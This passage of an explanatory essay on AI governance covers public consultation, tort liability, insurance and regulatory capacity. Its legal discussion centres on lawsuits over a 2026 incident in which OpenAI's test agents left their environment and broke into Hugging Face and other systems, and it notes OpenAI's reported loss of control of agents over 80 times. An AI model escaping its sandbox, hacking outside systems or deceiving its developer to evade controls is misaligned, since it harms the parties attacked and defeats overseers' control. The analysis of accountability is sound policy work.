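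A greater difficulty is that the companies would run the consultation about their own power. They could choose the questions and ignore the answers, so people would remain as dependent on them as before. Landemore expects principles with broad support to gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did. That took decades, and she argues for starting immediately because there may not be that much time. A consultation would give people more control if a legislature promised in advance to vote on its conclusions. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution's ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

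### What polls show about pace

Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it is proven safe and controllable or never be built. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its choice of question deserves some suspicion, but its result is consistent with Gallup's.

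Both polls were taken before the break-ins of 2026, which may have made people more cautious. Neither shows how long a delay people would accept or what they would give up for it. Someone who wants safety rules might change her mind if they postponed a treatment her child needed. The results undermine any claim that the public has tacitly agreed to a race, but they are too vague for a regulator to use in deciding whether to make developers wait 14 days or 90.

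A public statement of October 2025 went further and proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify whose buy-in would count or how to measure it.

### The case against asking

One objection is that most people know too little about AI to judge its risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive heard a similar argument that public discussion of nuclear power only stirs up objections to things people are not really worried about. It replied that many people were worried and ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks. Experts can also be wrong, and Hansson points out that for anyone outside the field, this possibility may be a large part of the risk. Experts on AI disagree with one another, and those who understand the newest models best often work for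 the companies that sell them. Still, an ordinary voter cannot assess a model's test results, so the public is better placed to decide how much risk is acceptable than to estimate how much there is.

Public decisions are also slow. Developers release new models every few months, and an assembly can easily take longer than that to recruit its members and report. This is a good argument against holding a vote on every training run, but a much weaker one against letting the public help set standing rules, such as which test results should stop a run. A company's staff could then apply those rules within minutes.

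The objection that democratic decisions are national is harder to answer. If Americans voted by 60% to 40% to accept a 1% risk of extinction, the minority would at least have had a vote and could campaign to reverse the result. The nurse in Melbourne could do neither. An American vote would make developers answer to more people, but for her the decision would only move from a foreign company to a foreign public. A treaty could give her government some influence, but negotiating it would slow the process further still.

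Delaying AI also harms people. About 60 million people die every year, and some of them might live if AI produced better medicines sooner. A dying patient could reasonably accept a 1% risk of death in return for a cure, but only for herself, and the risk from AI would fall on everyone.

Her interests still have to count. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent one death in ten. A year's delay would then lead to about six million more deaths. On average, it would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.9%. If Dario Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, a delay would easily achieve that reduction. If safety did not improve during the year, the delay would lose more lives than it saved. People who vote for a delay therefore need to know what developers and governments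 plan to do with the time.

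## Whether liability can make companies answer for a catastrophe

Someone who had no say in a risk may still be able to sue if it injures her. Under *tort law*, courts make people compensate those they wrongfully injure, and the prospect of paying should also make companies more careful. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that lawsuits are more than a stopgap until governments regulate AI properly. He also wants the law to change, because negligence can be hard to prove. He is the law professor who thought Hugging Face might struggle to prove it against OpenAI.

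### Three ways to sue

Suppose the family of the patient who died after an AI summary left out her penicillin allergy sues the developer in an American court. The rule the court applies determines what the family must prove.

| Rule | What the family must prove | The hardest part |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed the patient a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her death | What a careful developer would have done, and that it would have saved her |
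| Strict liability | The developer's activity was abnormally dangerous, and that danger caused her death | That summarising medical records is abnormally dangerous |
| Product liability | The model was a product with a defect, and the defect caused her death | That a model is a product, and that leaving out one allergy shows a defect |

Under *negligence*, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. Courts decide what care is reasonable, and they can find a company negligent even if it followed common industry practice. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the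 court still found negligence because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not excuse July's unmonitored tests by showing that its rivals did the same.

The family must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the death. If the developer skipped a test, they have to show that the test would have prevented it. Weil thinks this will often be too difficult, because nobody can trace how a skipped test led to one bad answer inside a model. Ramakrishnan replies that judges have relaxed such requirements before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. He also wants judges to let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot that encourages a child to kill himself. A summary that leaves out a dangerous allergy might also count as an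 obvious malfunction.

Negligence law also rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, the developer may owe the customer nothing. Ramakrishnan would close this gap by requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or a serious wrong if a person did it.

Under *strict liability*, a company pays even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026) published a model bill that would extend it to frontier AI, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would do this on their own. Courts usually apply the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and they are reluctant to apply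 it to anything in common use.

*Product liability* depends on a defect in what the company sold. Some forms of it are strict in the United States, but no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product. Product liability would also be of little use to Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its own models and had not sold them to anybody.

### The American cases

The first American lawsuits over general-purpose models mostly concern chatbots. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of safety researchers. OpenAI answered that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and taken reasonable precautions. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. That defence would be risky, since a jury might ask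 why the company had released something it could not control. A 2025 California law also bars a similar defence, preventing defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

After the summer's break-ins, three parties took OpenAI to court or added to existing claims.

| Who | When (2026) | Main claims | What they want |
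|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | New request on 28 September | Deception, negligence, defective products, public nuisance | A halt to new models that lack safeguards approved by a third party |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September | Unauthorised access to computers, unfair competition | An order against further break-ins and unfair practices |
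| California's attorney general | 16 November | Unfair competition, public nuisance | An order to stop, and damages |

Florida had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. In that complaint, its Attorney General's Office also sought to make Sam Altman personally liable, although the law normally protects a company's executives and shareholders from its debts. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* reports that the September request cited the attacks on Hugging Face and the Australian government website.

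LASST's claim is unusual because the agents did not break into LASST. LASST says it can sue because it spent its own staff time and money dealing with the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Hugging Face has not joined the case. A judge could therefore reject the claim without deciding whether OpenAI was responsible for the attack.

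California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a stronger position because he can sue on the public's behalf. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes his complaint that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The tugboat case suggests that this is a poor defence, though it may be a fair objection to California's choice of defendant.

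Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If an attorney general has this much trouble getting evidence, a bereaved family will have more, though a judge can order a company to hand over documents once a case has begun.

In September, Kovacs (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

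### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If the patient had died in Dublin, her family would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

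The directive also helps claimants prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. Mondaq's *The New Product Liability Directive* says that if the company doesn't comply, the court will presume a defect, though the company can try to prove otherwise. A developer can also be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update.

The directive would not have helped much in July. Only human beings can claim under it, which excludes Hugging Face, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December. National parliaments also have to turn it into law. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that Ireland had not published a draft law, though the government had said it would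 meet the deadline.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue companies at fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, abandoned it in early 2025 and formally withdrew it later that year. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) describes this as part of a move away from liability and towards rules that companies must follow before anyone is hurt. A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely mainly on its own country's law.

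### Tracing one death through five layers

In a 2026 paper, Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, proposes organising such cases by dividing the human choices behind an AI system into five layers. The Brighter Side of News describes the paper in *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*. The table applies these layers to the patient's death, with some invented details.

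| Layer | Who chose what | What might count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The developer rewarded short summaries | It did not penalise the model enough for leaving out vital facts |
| Training | The developer chose the example records | Few of them mentioned drug allergies |
| Deployment | The developer sold the model to hospitals, and this one bought it | The developer knew that one summary in 1,000 left out an allergy |
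| Use | The nurse relied on the summary | Her managers gave her no time to check it |
| Upkeep | The developer and the hospital monitored the model | Another hospital had already reported the same mistake |

At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide the responsibility. The nurse would probably owe nothing, because she followed her managers' instructions. The hospital can say that it tested the model, but if it checked 300 summaries, it had about a 74% chance of seeing no missing allergy. The developer knew how often the model omitted allergies, so it could foresee that a hospital producing thousands of summaries would eventually miss one. Its choice not to warn the hospital would be the family's best evidence.

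Hilbert gives no formula for dividing the damages, but points to the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which one polluter may have to pay the whole cost if nobody can separate its share from the others'. A similar rule would help the family, who could claim from whichever party had money. In another model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) objects that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. A contract might settle what the hospital and the developer owe each other, but the patient did not agree to it.

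Hilbert also suggests presuming a company was careless when a foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show it took adequate care. This would give developers a reason to keep good records. His framework helps identify decisions that people might overlook, such as rewarding short summaries, but a court would still have to decide which of those decisions were unreasonable.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

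Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have drawn on medieval English law on animals. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | *Pomeranian*: a city's advice chatbot | *Fox*: an open model that thousands of people have modified |
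| **High risk** | *Pit bull*: a system that prioritises emergency patients | *Wolf*: agents that earn money and create more agents without oversight |

The researchers compare AI agents to animals. The owners of Pomeranians and pit bulls must pay for the damage their animals cause, and pit bulls need stricter rules. People mostly tolerate foxes, though someone who releases a malicious model or is extremely careless could still be liable. The researchers want regulation to keep wolves away from anything dangerous. Weinstock suggests that agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and list what the agents are allowed to do. If nobody can trace an agent to a human, he would hold the agent itself liable, much as the law does with a corporation, and pay victims from an industry insurance pool or a government fund.

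Harvard Magazine presents the July agents as an early version of the wolf. They were closer to an escaped pit bull, since OpenAI owned them, ran them and could switch them off. Calling them wolves would wrongly excuse OpenAI. The wolf category makes more sense for an agent that copies itself onto other people's computers, but even then somebody built the first one, and a court could still ask whether that person was careless. A powerful open model with an identifiable maker but thousands of unknown users also does not fit well anywhere in the table.

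### When the damage exceeds what a company owns

Liability deters a company less as the possible harm grows beyond what the company can pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but if the developer is worth $200 billion, its own expected loss is at most $2 billion. Spending $5 billion to remove the risk would benefit society, but the developer would expect to lose less money by taking the risk.

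| Possible damage, at a 1% chance | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss | Share of the harm it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $2 billion | 2% |

A fund of $200 billion is realistic for a leading developer. Anthropic had roughly that much on hand after its share sale. Investors valued the company at far more, but most of that value comes from expected future profits, which could vanish after a disaster.

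Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles this problem better than strict liability, because a careful developer can avoid paying damages altogether. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion might cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
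| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The last column adds the programme's cost to the developer's expected loss. For the basic programme, that loss is $50 million (1% of $5 billion). Under strict liability, a developer that cared only about money would choose the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced one if courts accepted that as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million for the programme and owe no damages. On Ramakrishnan's numbers, negligence gives the developer too little incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, though he calls the incentive significant. That programme costs $200 million, and the developer can stay with the basic one for an expected $60 million. A court that insisted on the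 comprehensive programme could even make things worse, because the developer would have no financial reason to go beyond the basic one.

Nobody could sue after human extinction. A smaller disaster might leave survivors but destroy the courts, the banks or the records that would prove what had happened. Fear of a lawsuit cannot give developers a reason to avoid such disasters, though they have other reasons, including their own survival.

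### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If a smaller accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, the developer would owe *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond what would compensate the victim.

In the $1 trillion example, the developer's expected loss falls $8 billion short of the expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. If a court would charge the developer an extra $80 billion after that accident, the developer's expected loss would rise by $8 billion, and it would have a reason to care about the whole risk. If the chance of a small accident were only 2%, the court would have to charge $400 billion, twice what the developer is worth.

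So the method works only if dangerous models tend to cause small accidents before large ones, because a model that behaves well until it can do enormous damage would give courts nothing to punish before then. Weil accepts this limit in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. In a post for LawAI, a research institute, he also accepts that courts cannot sensibly hold a developer liable for harm that follows when its progress makes rivals speed up.

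The July break-in looks like the sort of warning Weil has in mind, because the direct damage was limited but similar agents could have disabled a hospital. But American law would probably not allow a large enough penalty. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An $80 billion penalty for an accident that did $100 million of damage would be 800 times the compensation.

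Huge penalties could also lead companies to hide near misses. Ramakrishnan worries that even ordinary liability discourages developers from testing for risks, because a record of what they knew can help the people who sue them. OpenAI has disclosed many incidents that no law required it to report, and it might disclose fewer if each could cost it billions. Weil's proposal would therefore need a duty to report near misses and a larger penalty for concealing one.

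### Insurance and the nuclear model

Compulsory insurance would provide money even if the developer went bankrupt. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a talk in which Weil combined strict liability with insurance requirements that increase as models gain dangerous capabilities. Insurers would charge careless developers more, so developers would pay for the risk before anyone was hurt. Insurers would also want to inspect developers' safeguards.

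But insurers would struggle to set a price, because they have no record of past AI catastrophes. They also rely on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but a single AI disaster could affect millions of policyholders at once. Their funds are also limited, so they would cap payouts.

The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear companies must have insurance, and after a large accident they all contribute to a common fund. The law caps their total liability, and Congress decides whether taxpayers will pay for the rest. Kierans and colleagues note that this arrangement is meant to compensate victims quickly, but that the damage from an accident could exceed the cap. They suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices.

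A cap would make the incentive problem worse unless the certification was strict. If five developers shared a $50 billion cap equally, a developer running a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster would expect to lose only $100 million. Sharing liability would give each developer a financial reason to object when another was careless, but careful developers would also have to pay for harm caused by careless ones.

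The table shows who would bear the cost of a $1 trillion disaster if the developer started with $200 billion. It assumes that the developer had already paid $80 billion for a near miss under Weil's plan, that compulsory insurance covered $100 billion, and that taxpayers paid everything above the nuclear-style cap.

| Arrangement | Developer | Insurers or other developers | Taxpayers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
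| Ordinary liability | $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $800 billion |
| Punitive damages for a near miss | $120 billion | $0 | $0 | $880 billion |
| Compulsory insurance | $200 billion | $100 billion | $0 | $700 billion |
| Nuclear model | $10 billion | $40 billion | $950 billion | $0 |

Punitive damages leave these victims with the least, because the developer has already given some of its money to the victims of the earlier accident. A court could avoid this by putting the penalty into a fund for later disasters. The nuclear model protects victims best and costs the developer least. But it depends on a government that is able and willing to pay, and American taxpayers might not feel responsible for the victims of a disaster in Melbourne.

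### The companies' objections

Many developers' arguments against stricter liability concern control. According to the AI-generated summary that opens McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, companies warn that open-source and unpredictable models make responsibility harder to assign. Hilbert's reply on unpredictability is persuasive, because a developer that cannot predict each answer may still know what kinds of mistakes its model makes.

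Another objection is that strict liability would make models less useful, because a developer would pay for the harm its model does but collect only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used an answer to harm herself, it might stop the model from answering these questions at all, and the many people who ask them innocently would get no answer. Weil would solve this by subsidising the beneficial kinds of AI. But a general subsidy would give the developer no reason to answer questions about doses, and a government could hardly set a separate subsidy for every kind of answer.

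The objection is strongest for open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor how other people use them or fix those people's copies. If it had to pay for all the harm those users caused, it would probably stop publishing powerful models, and defenders such as Hugging Face would lose tools they need. The European directive partly reflects this argument by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product may still be liable.

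A developer knows that it will lose control of a model's weights once it publishes them, so it has good reason to take more care before doing so. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to prove which open model the attacker used, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of who used it. A developer could therefore reduce its legal risk by choosing the more dangerous kind of release. Strict liability would not remove that incentive, but under negligence a court could at least ask the developer why it chose to publish the weights.

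## Whether governments have the capacity to do their part

Courts usually step in only after someone has been harmed, so preventing a catastrophe falls mainly to legislatures and regulators, which may lack the capacity to do this. To steer a technology, public bodies need information about it, experts who can interpret that information, authority to act on it, and enough speed and coordination for their actions to make a difference. Together these make up a government's *governance capacity*, and a government can have plenty of one of these and too little of another.

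### Too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that even a well-run government would have. While a technology is new, a government can change how it develops cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, people rely on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Few people in 1900 could have predicted what cars would do to the air, and by the time smog was a serious problem, cities depended on driving.

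Legislators who respond to this *Collingridge dilemma* by acting early may regulate the wrong thing. Several early AI rules used thresholds of training compute to identify the most advanced models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that developers then made models much better at reasoning by adding more training at the end, and that many of the thresholds would have missed these models. He would regulate companies instead of models because companies change more slowly.

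Waiting is no safer, because a health regulator that took two years to establish that AI summaries were harming patients might find that nurses could no longer manage without them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can reverse. A hospital can reverse a trial of AI summaries if nurses keep writing some of their own, but a developer cannot take back a powerful model's weights after publishing them.

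The *pacing problem* is that technology changes faster than the law. Better information would make the Collingridge dilemma less severe but would not speed up a legislature that needs two years to pass a bill, and a faster legislature could still pass the wrong bill if it lacked that information.

### What regulators can find out

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) test frontier models for their governments. CAISSI was known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models.

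| Body | Money and staff | What it can demand from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan; less than a third of the British institute's staff | Nothing |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | About $80–90 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Nothing |
| AI Office (EU) | 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on safety | Information, access to models and corrective measures, backed by fines |

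AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the American budget at $10 million and the British one at about eight times that, or about $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year loan, which brings the American budget to $15 million, and puts the British one at almost six times that, or almost $90 million. The two therefore roughly agree about the British budget.

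Developers have vastly more money than regulators. The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November would fund CAISSI for more than 8,000 years. A regulator does not need to match a developer's spending, since it costs much less to crash-test a car than to design one. But MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the British institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", and that cheaper ones can make a model look less capable than it is. An underfunded regulator may therefore tell the public that a dangerous model is safe.

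Britain's spending on its institute seems to produce results. According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Neither body can force a developer to cooperate, so legal powers do not explain the difference. Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, which makes its small budget a more likely explanation. CAISI may also have found vulnerabilities that nobody published.

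CAISI has stopped publishing its own findings. Senator Budd asked the White House about this in June (*CAISI Letter*, 2026), and AP reports that publication had not resumed by November. Failing to publish undoes much of the benefit of testing, because voters and foreign governments cannot act on results they don't see.

Some gaps in knowledge have little to do with budgets. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told AP that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world, even when they are only booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it made along the way. More money would pay for research into better tests, but governments cannot use those tests until researchers develop them.

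The AI Office's problem is different: it has many companies to supervise. Forkast (2026), a news site, reported that the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers on 29 August. If that is right, its safety and compliance teams have about two people for each provider, and those people also have other work. Anthropic alone was moving more than 100 employees into areas such as security and monitoring that autumn. The Commission wants to hire 38 more people for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people in total. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

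Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research organisation, sensibly suggested that the office concentrate for now on the few companies with the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

### Who can give an order

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models, demand access to their models, and order them to fix problems or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

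These powers may not cover internal tests like the one that went wrong in July, because the EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Foreign pressure could also discourage the Commission from using its powers. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences.

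In the United States, three states have passed laws for the largest developers.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Annual independent audit | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |

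The penalties are far smaller than European ones. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $3 million in about half an hour. But the laws apply to any frontier developer, wherever it is based, whose models people in those states can use. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

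Illinois has gone furthest. Its law, described in Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), will require large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. Reportable incidents will include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this happens outside a controlled test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the July break-in happened outside a test, since the agents started inside one but had left it by the time they finished.

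The Illinois audits will check whether a developer complies with its safety framework, as National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) explains, but the developer writes that framework itself. An honest auditor could therefore approve a company that follows an inadequate framework. Because the framework is published, outsiders could at least see that it was inadequate.

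None of these laws gives a state official the job of approving a model before release. The federal government has stopped releases anyway. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and that the administration delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISSI, which had the experts but no authority, seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision.

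Congress could connect the two, but the relevant bills have stalled. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISSI and have it license private organisations to audit models. Most Democrats objected to how far the draft would override state laws, and nobody had formally introduced it when Transformer reported on it. Supporters tried to put more money for CAISSI into the narrower AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also give the office a permanent legal basis, but a House committee's spending ceiling limited them to $20 million.

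The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence". Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team and an external auditor to check those controls, and a board committee to oversee the results. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not identify the auditors. A company that breaks the accord will therefore answer mainly to its own board.

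### Eighteen months

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028, almost 18 months later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this gives developers time to prepare. At least one developer needed little of that time. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI published a framework designed to fit all three state laws on the day the Illinois House passed the bill.

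One way to judge the delay is by how much AI may improve in the meantime. Researchers often measure progress by *task length*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts. If task length doubles every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in 18 months. If the best model could do one day's work when Pritzker signed the law, the best model when the audits start would then be able to do about a month's work.

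| If task length doubles every | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| 4 months | 4.5 | About 22-fold |
| 6 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 1.5 | Nearly 3-fold |

The result depends heavily on the assumed pace, which could easily change. Progress might slow if developers run short of chips or electricity, and it might speed up if AI does more of the research. Danger also does not rise in direct proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. A model that can do a month of bookkeeping is not 22 times as dangerous as one that can do a day of it, but a small improvement in hacking ability might make a model much more dangerous.

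Some rules also go out of date faster than others. A duty to report a break-in within 72 hours makes just as much sense for a much more capable model. Thresholds based on computing power become outdated sooner. Only a handful of models now exceed the threshold that all three states use, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators who cannot act quickly should therefore write duties that will still make sense later and leave technical details to someone who can revise them.

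A government can pass an AI law early and still delay applying it, as happened in Europe. The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives the new dates as December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2028.

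The accord moves much faster than either. On 3 December the White House said the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, three months after signing, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. If they meet those dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but they could also abandon these commitments as quickly as they made them.

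Governments can move quickly when they use executive power, as they did with the export controls on Anthropic's models, but coordination then becomes difficult. Transformer, citing Politico, names seven officials who joined the White House's first discussions about Mythos and describes a struggle between them that continued after the decision. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Appointing one person to coordinate the work could help, but so far the force has published no plan for who would do what if a model escaped.

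### Borrowing capacity from others

A government that lacks inspectors could license private ones. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify that developers meet a high standard of care. Developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, so they could adapt faster than a single agency. Early versions of California's SB 813 would similarly have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A related California bill, AB 1405, would have AI auditors enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct.

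Private auditors may try to please the companies that pay them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, and Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the same concern about the White House accord when she asks who audits the AI auditors. She has an interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells such audits, but the question is the right one. If the government licenses auditors, it needs enough experts of its own to recognise a bad one, so although private auditing lets a small agency do more, it cannot replace the agency.

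Suppose a certified model helps a customer attack a hospital, and the auditor had skipped the relevant tests. The auditor could lose its licence, and the officials who licensed it would have to explain their decision. But under Ball's plan the hospital might have no claim against the developer, so a legislature that adopted the plan should make sure the hospital could sue the auditor. The plan's protection for developers would not cover the July break-in, because it applies to misuse by customers and OpenAI was running the agents itself.

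Evaluators embedded in the companies would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors, but they work for the federal regulator. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would be there at the companies' invitation, and AP notes that the companies can limit their access or remove them. A company should be held responsible if an evaluator misses a danger because it withheld records, and so should an evaluator who saw the danger and kept quiet. A law could turn this arrangement into public capacity by giving evaluators a right of access and a duty to report serious problems to a regulator.

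Adaptive rules would help governments respond faster. A legislature can set a goal and let an agency revise the details as models change. An executive order that Trump signed in June similarly lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which new models the government's voluntary reviews cover. He could update that decision in days. If he chose wrongly, he and the president who gave him that job would both be responsible. But outsiders can hold him to account only if they can see the rules. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported in August that the government was keeping its rules for frontier models from the public.

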